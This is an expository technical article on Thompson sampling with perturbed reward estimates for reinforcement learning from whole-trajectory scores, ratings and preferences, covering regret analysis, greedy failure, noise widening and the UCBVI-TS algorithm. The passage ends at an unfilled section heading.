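# Thompson sampling with perturbed reward estimates in reinforcement learning from ratings and preferences

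## Learning a reward from ratings of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. In the textbook version, the environment returns a number, the reward, after every action, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Many tasks don't provide a reward after every action. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car. A person asked to score every action in every situation might refuse, given the "Sisyphean nature of this task". The same person could easily score a whole drive, give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick the better of two drives. The agent then has to work out which actions made a drive better or worse.

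Thompson sampling with perturbed reward estimates is a family of methods for learning a reward from ratings of behaviour. The agent fits a reward to the feedback it has so far and adds random noise, with more noise where feedback is scarce. It then computes the behaviour that would be best if the noisy reward were the true one, acts, collects new feedback and repeats the process.

### The decision process

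The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, where H is the horizon. At each step it observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities form the transition model and depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. Each pair (s, a) has an average reward r(s, a), which the agent does not know. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, written τ.

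A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state and step. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode played under it. Planning means computing the best policy for a given reward and transition model, and dynamic programming does this by working backwards from the last step. At the last step, it picks the action with the highest reward in each state. At each earlier step, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. This takes little computation, but it works only if the reward is defined for individual state-action pairs.

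For a problem small enough to write out as a table, let the feature vector φ(τ) count how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair, and let the reward parameter θ* list the true rewards of those pairs in the same order. The total reward of the trajectory is then the inner product φ(τ)·θ*. The value of a policy has the same form. By definition it is the sum, over steps and over pairs, of the probability of being at that pair at that step times the pair's reward. Summing over steps first turns the probabilities into an expected number of visits, so

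V(π) = φ(π)·θ*,

where φ(π) is the expected feature vector under π. Value is therefore linear in the unknown θ*, and nearly everything later depends on that. In larger problems a known list of d features for each pair replaces the visit counts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, work in a linear MDP, where both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in such features, and φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory.

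The toy example used below has one state, two actions (left and right) and two steps per episode. Going left twice has feature vector (2, 0), going right twice has (0, 2), and going once in each direction has (1, 1).

Regret measures how well the agent learns. It is the total value lost by not following the best policy π* from the beginning:

Regret(K) = sum over episodes k of [V(π*) − V(π_k)].

The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if regret grows like √K, but if regret grows in proportion to K, that loss stays the same and the agent has stopped improving.

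### Three kinds of feedback

Efroni and colleagues study the most informative of the three, a noisy total score at the end of the episode:

y = φ(τ)·θ* + noise.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, also treat a yes-or-no rating, with

P(thumbs-up) = sigmoid(φ(τ)·θ*), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A total reward of 0 gets a thumbs-up half the time, a total of 2 gets one 88% of the time, and a total of −2 only 12% of the time. (In their model τ can also be one segment of an episode.)

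In a comparison the agent produces two trajectories and someone picks the better one. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, let the answer depend on the difference in reward. The usual special case is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = sigmoid(φ(τ₁)·θ* − φ(τ₀)·θ*).

Because the agent runs two policies per round in this setting, Wu and Sun's regret adds up the shortfall of both.

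In all three cases, the feedback depends on behaviour only through the inner product of a known vector with the same unknown θ*, so the same method of measuring uncertainty and adding noise can be used for all of them. For a comparison, the known vector is the difference φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀).

Scores and yes-or-no answers are on different scales. The average score of a trajectory is its reward, so no conversion is needed. The average of many yes-or-no answers is a probability between 0 and 1, while rewards can be any size and either sign. A link function, here the sigmoid, therefore maps rewards to probabilities. Du and colleagues explain that where the sigmoid is nearly flat, almost every answer is the same, so good behaviour is hard to tell from bad. This effect grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

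Comparisons also don't reveal the overall level of reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes that preferences depend on the reward only through differences. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between two H-step trajectories. It doesn't change the ranking of policies either, so the agent can choose between policies without the overall level.

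An agent learning from ratings tries to maximise the underlying reward that determines how likely a thumbs-up is, which can differ from maximising thumbs-ups. Suppose one policy always earns a total reward of 2 and another earns 0 or 6 with equal chance. The second has the higher average reward, 3 against 2, but gets a thumbs-up less often, about 75% of the time against 88%. Du and colleagues chose the reward objective partly for computational reasons. If the aim is to maximise thumbs-ups, the best action can depend on how the episode has gone so far, and ordinary dynamic programming over states then fails to find it.

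### Fitting the reward

With total scores the agent can estimate θ* by least squares, plus a small penalty on large values. With yes-or-no answers the natural choice is the penalised maximum likelihood estimate. Write φᵢ for the feature vector behind answer i (or the difference of two, for a comparison) and yᵢ for the answer, 1 or 0. The estimate θ̂ is the θ that maximises

sum over i of [yᵢ log sigmoid(φᵢ·θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sigmoid(φᵢ·θ))] − (λ/2)‖θ‖².

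The bracket is the log-probability of the answer received. The last term, with weight λ, pulls the estimate towards zero. The whole expression is concave, so it has a single peak, which standard numerical methods find quickly.

Now the toy case. Suppose the agent has gone left twice in four episodes and got three thumbs-up, and has gone right twice in one episode and got a thumbs-down. Take λ = 1. No episode mixed the actions, so the problem splits in two. For the reward of left, θ₁, setting the derivative to zero gives

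2·(3 − 4·sigmoid(2θ₁)) = θ₁.

Without the penalty the right-hand side would be 0 and the solution θ₁ = ½ log 3 ≈ 0.55, at which the predicted approval rate is exactly the observed three quarters. With the penalty, trial and error on a calculator gives θ₁ ≈ 0.42 and a predicted approval rate of 70%. For right the condition is

−2·sigmoid(2θ₂) = θ₂,

with solution θ₂ ≈ −0.52 and a predicted approval rate of 26%. Here the penalty is essential. With a single thumbs-down and no penalty, a lower θ₂ always makes the data more probable, and the estimate runs off to minus infinity.

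### Why the best estimate is not enough

Planning as if the estimate θ̂ were correct is called the greedy approach, and it can fail permanently.

Suppose the true rewards in the toy case are 0.5 for left and 1 for right. Going right twice is then best, and the one thumbs-down it received had only a 12% chance. The greedy agent goes left because it estimates the reward at 0.42 for left and −0.52 for right. As it collects more ratings of left, its estimate for left settles near the true 0.5. It gets no new ratings of right, so that estimate stays at −0.52. Unless left gets an unlikely run of thumbs-downs, the agent loses 1 unit of reward in every episode from then on.

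*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) suggests that this case is not contrived. The paper characterises exactly when greedy choice fails in bandit problems, which are decision problems with a single step, for any finite set of candidate reward functions. An extension covers episodic reinforcement learning. Greedy choice fails when there is a decoy, a wrong reward function that correctly predicts the reward of the action it ranks highest, even though another action is better. Once the agent settles on the decoy's highest-ranked action, all further data are consistent with the decoy, so the agent never switches. In linear bandits, where reward is an inner product as above, the paper finds that greedy choice fails on almost all problem instances, in the sense that the agent gets stuck with some positive probability, which may be very small.

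The crudest way to keep the agent from getting stuck on a wrong estimate is to have it ignore the estimate with some small probability and pick an action at random. This works, but the random picks are as likely to land on an action the data have already ruled out as on one the agent knows little about.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Both of the better remedies use the uncertainty of the estimate. An optimistic agent keeps a set of reward parameters that are plausible given the data, and picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. This often amounts to adding a bonus to the estimated value that is larger where data are scarce. If the chosen policy turns out to be bad, the agent learns something from its failure. But the agent must search over policies and parameters jointly, which is computationally intractable for whole-trajectory feedback.

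Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, replaces the search with a random draw of one plausible parameter, and the agent then acts optimally for that parameter. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that succeed or fail. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. A greedy agent would always take the first. Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability, given the data, that it is the best one, which is 0.82 for the first, 0.18 for the third and almost zero for the second. The second and third actions have similar estimated success rates, around 0.4, but Thompson sampling takes the third more often because its success rate is much less certain.

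An agent learning from ratings can also use a standard planner, because a drawn θ̃ is an ordinary reward for each state-action pair.

### Exact posterior or added noise

In the original, Bayesian version, the agent starts with a prior distribution over θ*, updates it by Bayes' rule, and draws its random sample from the resulting posterior. If the prior and the noise in the scores are both normal, the posterior is also normal and easy to sample from. With yes-or-no answers and a sigmoid link, the posterior has no convenient form. *PG-TS* (2018) calls it intractable and describes the common workaround, the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. Russo and colleagues take the covariance of that distribution from the curvature at the peak, and show the method learning from simulated yes-or-no ratings of driving routes.

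In the toy case, the penalty with λ = 1 is equivalent to a standard normal prior, so θ̂ is already the peak of the posterior. The curvature there gives standard deviations of about 0.48 for left and 0.75 for right. About 15% of draws rank right above left. In those episodes the agent goes right, and the rating it receives can begin to correct the mistake.

Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, showed that for linear bandits the Bayesian story is optional. Their agent computes

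θ̃ = θ̂ + β·Σ^(−1/2)·η,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data (the sum of outer products of past feature vectors, plus a regularising term), β is the confidence radius of the estimate, and η is a random vector. It need not come from any posterior. It has to satisfy two conditions: in every direction it must exceed 1 with at least some fixed probability, and its length must rarely exceed roughly √d, up to logarithmic factors. The first makes the agent optimistic often enough to keep exploring, and the second limits the damage when the noise misleads it. This is the perturbed estimate of the title.

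According to Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, the noise distribution in the classic analyses matches the true posterior only when the prior and errors are both normal. Those analyses also use noise wider than the posterior. Jaiswal and colleagues show that this widening has a Bayesian interpretation, as sampling from a "tempered" posterior that counts each observation at about 1/d of its full weight.

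### Two kinds of regret

Whether the extra width is necessary depends on which kind of regret one wants to bound. Worst-case (frequentist) regret treats θ* as fixed, and a bound on it must hold for every problem instance the theory allows. Bayesian regret averages over θ* drawn from the prior. A worst-case bound is the stronger guarantee, since a bound that holds for every θ* also holds on average.

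Sampling from the correct posterior is enough for Bayesian regret. The true and sampled parameters then have the same distribution given the data, so on average the agent does not overestimate or underestimate the best achievable value. This argument does not apply to worst-case regret. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) constructs linear bandits on which sampling without the extra width suffers regret proportional to time for a period exponential in d. A mismatch between the true noise or prior and what the algorithm assumes can be enough to cause this, even if the true noise is smaller than assumed.

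More recently, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) proved in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* that unwidened noise achieves near-optimal worst-case regret when the set of available actions is smooth and round, like a ball. The theorem doesn't apply to tabular decision processes, because the feature vectors that policies can reach in them form a polytope, with flat faces and corners.

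### What the models assume

Most of the theory makes two assumptions about the person giving the feedback. One is that the total reward is a sum of the rewards at each step. Someone who rates a drive by its most frightening moment violates this assumption, and no θ will reproduce their ratings exactly. Some theoretical work on preferences, including *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, drops the assumption, but then the simple planning step above no longer works, because dynamic programming needs a reward for each step.

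The other assumption is that the agent knows the link function. Zhang and Ying (2025) argue in *Sign-SZPO* that human preferences vary over time and between people, and that a fixed logistic curve describes them poorly. Their method assumes little more than a smooth link under which the better option is more likely to win. It compares batches of trajectories from the current policy and a slightly altered one, takes a majority vote, and moves the policy towards the winner. Its guarantee is weaker. The method provably approaches a policy that small changes cannot noticeably improve, but this need not be the best policy, and the theorem does not bound the regret during learning.

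## Scores for whole trajectories: noise instead of an optimistic search

Total scores need no link function, so they show the method at its simplest. Efroni and colleagues study a table-sized problem with S states and A actions, where every step earns a reward between 0 and 1. In the easier of their two settings the agent already knows the transition model. It can therefore compute the expected visit counts φ(π) of any policy, and the only unknowns are the SA average rewards listed in θ*. (An agent that must learn the transitions too needs a further bonus for them.)

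### Recovering step rewards from totals

The agent fits the rewards by least squares. After k episodes with visit counts φ(τᵢ) and scores yᵢ, the estimate θ̂ minimises

sum over i of (φ(τᵢ)·θ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

and the solution is

θ̂ = Σ⁻¹ · (sum over i of yᵢφ(τᵢ)), where Σ = λI + sum over i of φ(τᵢ)φ(τᵢ)ᵀ.

The fit uses the counts the agent recorded, φ(τ), rather than the expected counts, φ(π). An agent can record φ(τ) without knowing the transitions, so it can use the same estimator in that harder setting.

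How well the agent can predict a policy's value depends on the direction of φ(π). Define the width of a policy as

w(π) = √(φ(π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(π)),

and define the width of any other vector in the same way. Go back to the toy problem and suppose the agent goes once left and once right in each of 100 episodes, with λ = 1. Every score then reveals only the sum of the two rewards. The matrix Σ has 101 on the diagonal and 100 off it. The width of (1, 1) has fallen to 0.10, so the agent knows the sum well. The width of (1, −1), the difference between the two rewards, is 1.41, exactly what it was before the first episode. The agent has no idea how the total splits between left and right, and it will find out only by playing something else.

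To turn widths into error bounds, Efroni and colleagues adapt a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved for linear bandits in 2011. With probability at least 1 − δ/10, in all episodes at once and for every policy,

|φ(π)·θ̂ − V(π)| ≤ β·w(π),

where the confidence radius is

β = √(¼·SAH·log(10(1 + kH²/λ)/δ)) + √(λSA).

The first term comes from the randomness of the rewards, and the second from the penalty. Efroni and colleagues set λ = H, which makes both terms of order √(SAH), up to logarithmic factors.

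### The optimistic rule and why it is hard to compute

An optimistic agent plays the policy that maximises

φ(π)·θ̂ + β·w(π).

This index is the highest value that any plausible reward parameter gives the policy. Efroni and colleagues prove that the rule has regret of order SAH√K, up to logarithmic factors, but finding the policy that maximises the index is difficult.

Dynamic programming can't do the optimistic search, because the width isn't a sum over steps. In the toy problem with equal estimated rewards, β = 1 and Σ = diag(4, 4), going left twice or right twice has a bonus of 1, while going once each way has a bonus of only 0.71. The better second step is therefore the one that repeats the first. A planner that works backwards can't determine which step that is, because it has to choose the second step before the first, and both first steps lead to the same state.

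Adding the history to the state does not solve the problem if transitions are random. The bonus is computed from the expected visit counts, which average over all the ways the episode could go. So if a coin flip sends the agent down one of two branches, the benefit of going left in one branch depends on what the policy does in the other.

Geometrically, the optimistic search has to maximise the index, a convex function of φ(π), over the polytope of achievable vectors. The maximum is at a corner, and each corner is the visit vector of some deterministic policy. Moving downhill leads to the minimum of a convex function, but an uphill search can stop at a corner that is higher than its surroundings without being the highest. There are also too many deterministic policies to check one by one. With A actions there are A^(SH) of them, so even 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps give 2^100, or about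 10^30.

Efroni and colleagues cite *Maximizing a class of utility functions over the vertices of a polytope* (Atamtürk and Gómez, 2016), which shows that a closely related problem is NP-hard. The problem is to find the corner x of a polytope that maximises a linear function of x plus a strictly concave function of a second linear function of x. It is hard even when the corners are the paths through a network. The optimistic index has this form when Σ is diagonal and no episode visits a pair twice, because each count is then 0 or 1 and equals its own square, which makes the width the square root of a linear function.

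NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and the problem may be easier for the matrices that an agent meets in practice. Atamtürk and Gómez also give a fast approximation that achieves at least 4/5 of the maximum for the square root, and in their experiments a similar approach usually came within 1–2% of the maximum. But a guarantee of 4/5 isn't enough for the regret proof. The chosen policy's index could stay a fixed fraction below the best value in every episode, however much data the agent collects, and a fixed loss per episode makes regret grow in proportion to K.

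### Drawing the noise and planning

The Thompson sampling version keeps the estimator and replaces the search. In each episode the agent does the following:

1. It computes θ̂ and Σ from the past episodes.
2. It draws a noise vector ξ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance v²Σ⁻¹. To do this, it draws SA independent standard normal numbers and multiplies the resulting vector by v·Σ^(−1/2).
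3. It forms the perturbed estimate θ̃ = θ̂ + ξ.
4. It runs dynamic programming with θ̃ as the reward, which gives a policy π_k maximising φ(π)·θ̃.
5. It plays π_k, records the visited pairs and the total score, and updates θ̂ and Σ.

The noise scale is v = √(9·SAH·log(10kH²/δ)), which makes v at least as large as β. The agent draws the noise once, before planning, so step 4 is an ordinary planning problem, although some sampled rewards may be negative or above 1.

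The matrix Σ⁻¹ controls both the size of the noise and its correlation across pairs. After the 100 episodes of going once each way, the noise terms for left and right have a correlation of −0.99, so a draw that raises the reward of left lowers the reward of right by almost as much. The draws therefore vary the split between the two rewards freely but barely change their sum, which the agent has already learned.

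Each episode takes on the order of (SA)³ + S²A(H + A) operations, according to Efroni and colleagues. The first term, for the matrix root in step 2, is usually the larger. For 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the formula gives about ten thousand operations, far fewer than a search through 10^30 policies would need.

### Greedy, optimistic and sampled choices in one example

Suppose the agent in the toy problem has gone left twice in each of 25 episodes, with an average total of 1.0, and right twice in one other episode, with a total of 0.8. If we ignore the small effect of λ, θ̂ = (0.5, 0.4) and Σ = diag(100, 4). We set β = v = 1 to keep the numbers round.

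| | Left twice, (2, 0) | Right twice, (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Width | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Optimistic index | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Sampled value | mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.2 | mean 0.8, standard deviation 1.0 |

The greedy agent goes left every time. The optimistic agent goes right every time, as long as these are its data. For the sampling agent, the sampled value of right minus that of left is normal with mean −0.2 and standard deviation √(0.2² + 1²) ≈ 1.02. This difference is positive 42% of the time, so the agent goes right in 42% of draws. (Going once each way never comes out on top. Its optimistic index is 1.41, and its sampled value always lies halfway between the other two.)

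The agents also differ in how they stop exploring. If right keeps scoring 0.8, the optimistic agent plays it six more times, until right's index drops to 1.18, and then switches to left. Given the same seven episodes of right, the sampling agent would still go right in 32% of draws, and that share shrinks gradually from there.

### Why regret grows only like √K

Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the sampling algorithm is at most of order (SA)^(3/2)·H√K for every K, up to logarithms. The proof begins by splitting the loss in episode k in two:

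V(π*) − V(π_k) = [V(π*) − φ(π_k)·θ̃] + [φ(π_k)·θ̃ − V(π_k)].

The first bracket is the true best value minus the best sampled value. The second is the chosen policy's sampled value minus its true value. Under the optimistic rule, the index replaces the sampled value, so the first bracket is never positive as long as the confidence bound holds, and the proof only has to bound the second. Sampled values are sometimes pessimistic, so the proof for a sampling agent has to bound both.

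**Overrating the chosen policy.** The second bracket equals φ(π_k)·(θ̂ − θ*) + φ(π_k)·ξ. The confidence bound limits the estimation error to β·w(π_k). The noise term is more delicate. For a policy fixed in advance, φ(π)·ξ would be normal with standard deviation v·w(π). But the agent plans after drawing the noise, so it tends to choose policies whose value the noise has raised. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds for all policies at once. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

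|φ(π)·ξ| ≤ v·w(π)·‖ζ‖,

where ζ is the vector of SA standard normal numbers behind the draw. The length of ζ is typically about √(SA), and with probability at least 1 − 1/k⁴ it is no more than √(SA) + √(16 log k).

The best policy π* does not depend on the noise, so its sampled value φ(π*)·θ̃ is normal, with standard deviation v·w(π*) and mean at least V(π*) − β·w(π*). Because v ≥ β, the true value V(π*) is at most one standard deviation above the mean. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time. Efroni and colleagues use a convenient lower bound of 1/(2√(2πe)), about 0.12. The chosen policy has the highest sampled value, so with at least this constant probability its sampled value is optimistic, meaning that it exceeds V(π*).

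In the two-policy example, the true value of going right twice is 1.8 in the worst case the confidence bound allows. Its sampled value exceeds 1.8 in 16% of draws.

**An independent copy of the noise.** A 12% chance of optimism doesn't yet say how bad the other 88% of draws are. To bound them, the proof adapts an argument that Russo published in 2019. Let M be the best sampled value, φ(π_k)·θ̃, and let M̄ be its average over the noise, given the data so far. Let G = V(π*) − M̄ be the average shortfall. If G is negative, there is nothing to bound. Otherwise M exceeds its own average by at least G with probability at least 1/c, where c = 2√(2πe) ≈ 8.3. Hence

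G ≤ c · E[max(M − M̄, 0)].

The sampled value can't be too low on average unless it also fluctuates a lot. In the example, M̄ is 1.31, so if the true best value is 1.8, the shortfall is 0.49.

It remains to bound the fluctuation. Imagine a second noise vector ξ′, drawn independently from the same distribution. The best value under ξ′ also has average M̄, and it is at least the value that π_k would have under ξ′, because π_k is just one of the policies available. So M − M̄ is at most the average, over ξ′, of φ(π_k)·(ξ − ξ′). The estimate θ̂ has cancelled out, and so has the unknown θ*. What is left is noise multiplied by the visit vector of the policy that the agent actually plays, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers it. (The ξ′ part in fact averages to zero, since π_k does not depend on ξ′. Efroni and colleagues bound it anyway, which roughly doubles the constant.)

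Putting the two brackets together, the expected loss in episode k is at most

[(2c + 1)·v·(√(SA) + √(16 log k)) + β] · E[w(π_k)],

plus a term that shrinks like 1/k² and adds little in total. The loss is now in terms of the width of the policy that the agent plays, and playing a policy is what shrinks its width.

**Adding up the widths.** The last step uses the elliptical potential lemma, which limits how often an agent can play trajectories it is uncertain about. If the agent always goes left twice, the width in episode k is about 2/√(4k) = 1/√k, and these widths sum to about 2√K. In general, an episode with visit counts φ(τ) multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + w², where w is the width of φ(τ). After K episodes the determinant is at most (λ + KH²/(SA))^(SA), so its logarithm is at most SA times a logarithm of K. The squared widths therefore sum to at most order H·SA, up to logarithms.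 The factor H appears because a visit vector can have length H while λ is only H, so a squared width can be as large as H. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the widths sum to at most order √(H·SA·K), up to logarithms.

The loss involves the width of the expected counts φ(π_k), while Σ grows by the observed counts φ(τ_k). Efroni and colleagues handle this mismatch with what they call the expected elliptical potential lemma. The width is a convex function, so w(π_k) is at most the expected width of the observed counts. The gaps between expected and observed widths have mean zero given the past, and they add up to order √(HK) at most, up to logarithms.

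The theorem follows from multiplying three factors. The noise scale v is of order √(SAH), the length of the noise vector contributes √(SA), and the widths sum to √(H·SA·K), so the product is (SA)^(3/2)·H√K. Moving from expected losses to the agent's actual losses adds only order H√K.

### What sampling costs

The optimistic rule needs only β, of order √(SAH), where sampling needs v·√(SA). Its bound is therefore SAH√K, smaller by a factor of √(SA).

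For 10 states and 2 actions the factor is about 4.5, but it has a larger effect on how many episodes it takes for the guarantee to become informative. An episode can't lose more than H, so regret can never exceed HK, and a bound is informative only when it is below that. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the optimistic bound drops below HK after (SA)² = 400 episodes and the sampling bound after (SA)³ = 8,000.

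The constants make things worse. In the same problem with 10 steps, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes in which the agent spread its visits evenly, the prescribed v is about 174. The noise on each reward then has a standard deviation of about 7.5, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the score noise were normal with standard deviation √H/2, the largest value that the analysis allows for, a matching Bayesian posterior would need a scale of only √H/2 ≈ 1.6, and the noise on each reward would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Anyone using the algorithm would probably reduce v, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

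The extra factor comes from linear bandits. With known transitions, choosing a policy means choosing a vector φ(π) from a fixed set and observing its inner product with θ*, plus noise. This is a linear bandit with dimension d = SA. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved a regret bound of d^(3/2)√T over T rounds, which was the best at the time for any computationally efficient algorithm and within a factor of √d of the theoretical limit. They also proved a bound of d√(T log N) for N available actions. It rarely helps here, because there are A^(SH) policies, so log N = SH log A, which is usually no smaller than SA.

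Abeille and Lazaric reached the same rate with a different proof. In their proof, an optimistic draw has a small loss and leads the agent to an action whose outcome improves the estimate in the directions that matter for later regret. The extra √d comes from making such draws frequent enough. *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) derives the same bound from a more general argument.

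Efroni and colleagues point out that the optimistic bound is a factor of √H above SA√(HK), the best possible rate for general linear bandits with this much noise. They leave open whether the special structure of visit vectors allows an even lower rate. Du and colleagues later improved the bound for scores by adding a planned exploration phase, and Liu and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound for the version with linear features.

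An algorithm outside the optimism and sampling families poses a more serious challenge to the trade-off. In *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) give an efficient algorithm for known transitions whose regret is of order H²√(SAK) when SA is at least H². They also prove that no algorithm can do better in their setting, up to logarithmic factors. Their setting is harder in one respect, because an adversary may change the losses between episodes and between steps. If each state at each step counts as a separate state, Efroni and colleagues' sampling bound becomes H^(5/2)·(SA)^(3/2)·√K, which is larger by a factor of √H·SA.

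The method estimates, for each state, action and step, the expected total loss of an episode that passes through that point, instead of fitting a reward. The loss incurred before reaching a state doesn't depend on the action the agent takes there, so it cancels when the agent compares actions. A total score is therefore enough to tell which action is better. The agent shifts probability towards the better actions and subtracts a bonus from the estimated loss of actions that lead to rarely visited states.

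So the computational hardness is due to the optimistic rule, not to learning from total scores. In this setting, perturbed rewards are appealing because they are simple, can use a standard planner, and extend to other kinds of feedback, although their regret is not the best known.

### Whether the wider noise is necessary

In the proof, a saving would have to come from a smaller noise scale v. If v were of order √H, as in a Bayesian posterior, v·√(SA) would be of order √(SAH), the same as β, and sampling would match optimism. But v would then be smaller than β by a factor of about √(SA), so the true value of the best policy could lie √(SA) standard deviations above its sampled mean. In that case, the probability of optimism would be exponentially small instead of constant.

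Hamidi and Bayati showed that this can happen. They compare the error vector θ* − θ̂ with the random displacement θ̃ − θ̂, which has to offset it. In d dimensions, a random displacement has only about 1/√d of its length in any given direction. If the error is also random, its component along the best action is about as small as the displacement's. But if the error points along the best action, the displacement is almost never large enough in that direction to offset it.

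One of their examples has only three actions and 3d parameters. The true parameters are all close to some μ > 0, while the algorithm's prior centres them on zero. The first action is the zero vector, which gives no reward and no information. The second action's reward is minus the sum of the first d parameters, divided by √d, which is about −μ√d. The third action's reward is the same plus the sum of the other 2d parameters, also divided by √d. This comes to about +μ√d, the highest of the three.

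With probability about 1/4, the agent tries the second action first. The bad result raises its estimates of the first d parameters, which lowers the predicted reward of the third action too. Both actions now have a predicted reward of about −μ√d/2, so the agent switches to the zero action and learns nothing more. For μ = 1 and d = 100, the predicted reward of the best action is about −5, with a standard deviation of 1.6 under sampling, and the agent tries it about once in 1,300 rounds. For d = 400, the agent tries it less than once in a billion rounds.

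Hamidi and Bayati also simulated this example and another in which the available actions change over time and the rewards contain no noise. The expected number of wrong choices grew exponentially with d, as the theory predicts.

A correct prior removes this particular failure on average. *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits* (Zhang and Combes, 2024) reports a related paradox in problems where the agent picks a combination of items and sees each item's reward separately. An agent that knows the type of reward distribution and samples from the correct posterior can do exponentially worse than one that samples from a well-chosen normal distribution.

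Widening the noise avoids the trap but increases regret. Jaiswal and colleagues prove that the widened sampler suffers regret of order d^(3/2)√T on some problems, so a better proof can't remove the extra factor. In their example, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 for each of d coordinates, and the best choice is the sign of that coordinate's parameter. Each parameter has size proportional to √(d/T). The widened noise is as large as the parameters for all T rounds, so the agent keeps getting a constant fraction of the signs wrong. The regret is therefore of order d · T · √(d/T) = d^(3/2)√T.

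It is less clear how much of this carries over to decision processes. No policy has a zero visit vector, because every visit vector sums to H. But a policy whose rewards the agent already knows well can play the same role, since repeating it reveals nothing about the alternatives. Jaiswal and colleagues' example also closely resembles a decision process in which the agent walks through a corridor of S rooms in order and chooses between two doors in each. The choices are independent, so the possible visit vectors form a hypercube with one dimension per room. Even a simple decision process can therefore have the shape on which widened noise performs badly, although the lower bound was proved for bandits.

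Hamidi and Bayati give conditions under which much less widening is enough. The best action has to vary enough from round to round that it doesn't keep pointing in any one direction, and the uncertainty has to be of similar size in all directions. Their modified algorithm checks the second condition as it runs and uses the full width only when the check fails. In a simulation with 50 parameters and 100 fresh random actions per round, the uncertainty evened out across directions, and the modified algorithm performed much more like the unwidened sampler than like the fully widened one. A decision process with a fixed start state fails the first condition, because the best policy has the same visit vector in every episode.

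Abeille and colleagues argue that the usual proofs are too demanding because they count only the benefit of optimistic draws. A pessimistic draw also produces data, which on average shrink the uncertainty and reduce later losses. By counting this benefit, they avoid widening the noise on round action sets. They describe Hamidi and Bayati's examples as the opposite extreme, with a "trap" action that loses reward and yields no information. The polytope of visit vectors lies between these extremes, and Efroni and colleagues ask whether its structure permits a better bound for sampling.

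## Unknown transitions: combining reward noise with a transition bonus

An agent usually has to learn the transition model as well as the rewards, and planning with an estimated model can fail in the same way as planning with an estimated reward. Suppose an action leads to a valuable state half the time, but the agent's first three tries all lead elsewhere, which happens one time in eight. A greedy agent may then estimate that the action never reaches the valuable state, and never try it again.

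Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI-TS (Upper Confidence Bound Value Iteration and Thompson Sampling), adds noise to the reward estimate, exactly as it would with known transitions. It handles uncertainty about the transitions with a bonus from UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017 for agents that see every reward.

### A bonus for each state-action pair

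The agent sees only the total reward, but it sees each transition. It can therefore count its visits n(s, a) to each state-action pair and estimate P(s′ | s, a) by P̄(s′ | s, a), the fraction of those visits that led to s′.

In each episode the agent adds up three vectors, each with one entry per state-action pair:

θ̃ = θ̂ + ξ + b.

(Efroni and colleagues write r̂ for the estimate, so in their notation the sum is r̂ + ξ + b.) The least-squares estimate θ̂ and the noise ξ, with covariance v²Σ⁻¹, are the same as before. The bonus in episode k is

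b(s, a) = H·√(log(40·SAH²k³/δ) / n(s, a)),

or about H/√n(s, a). For a pair the agent has never visited, the formula uses n = 1. With H = 20 and the logarithm left out, a pair with 4 visits gets a bonus of 10, and a pair with 400 visits gets a bonus of 1. The factor H is there because landing in a different state can change the value of the rest of the episode by up to H.

The agent then runs dynamic programming on P̄ with θ̃ as the reward. This gives the policy that maximises φ̄(π)·θ̃, where φ̄(π) lists the predicted visit counts for π under the estimated model. All three vectors are fixed before planning starts, so this is one ordinary planning problem, as with known transitions.

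The prescribed bonus and noise are large relative to the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode, δ = 0.05 and visits spread evenly, the bonus on each state-action pair is about 5.4 after 1,000 episodes, and the noise on each reward has a standard deviation of about 16. After 100,000 episodes, the bonus is about 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 1.8.

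### Why the rewards can't have the same kind of bonus

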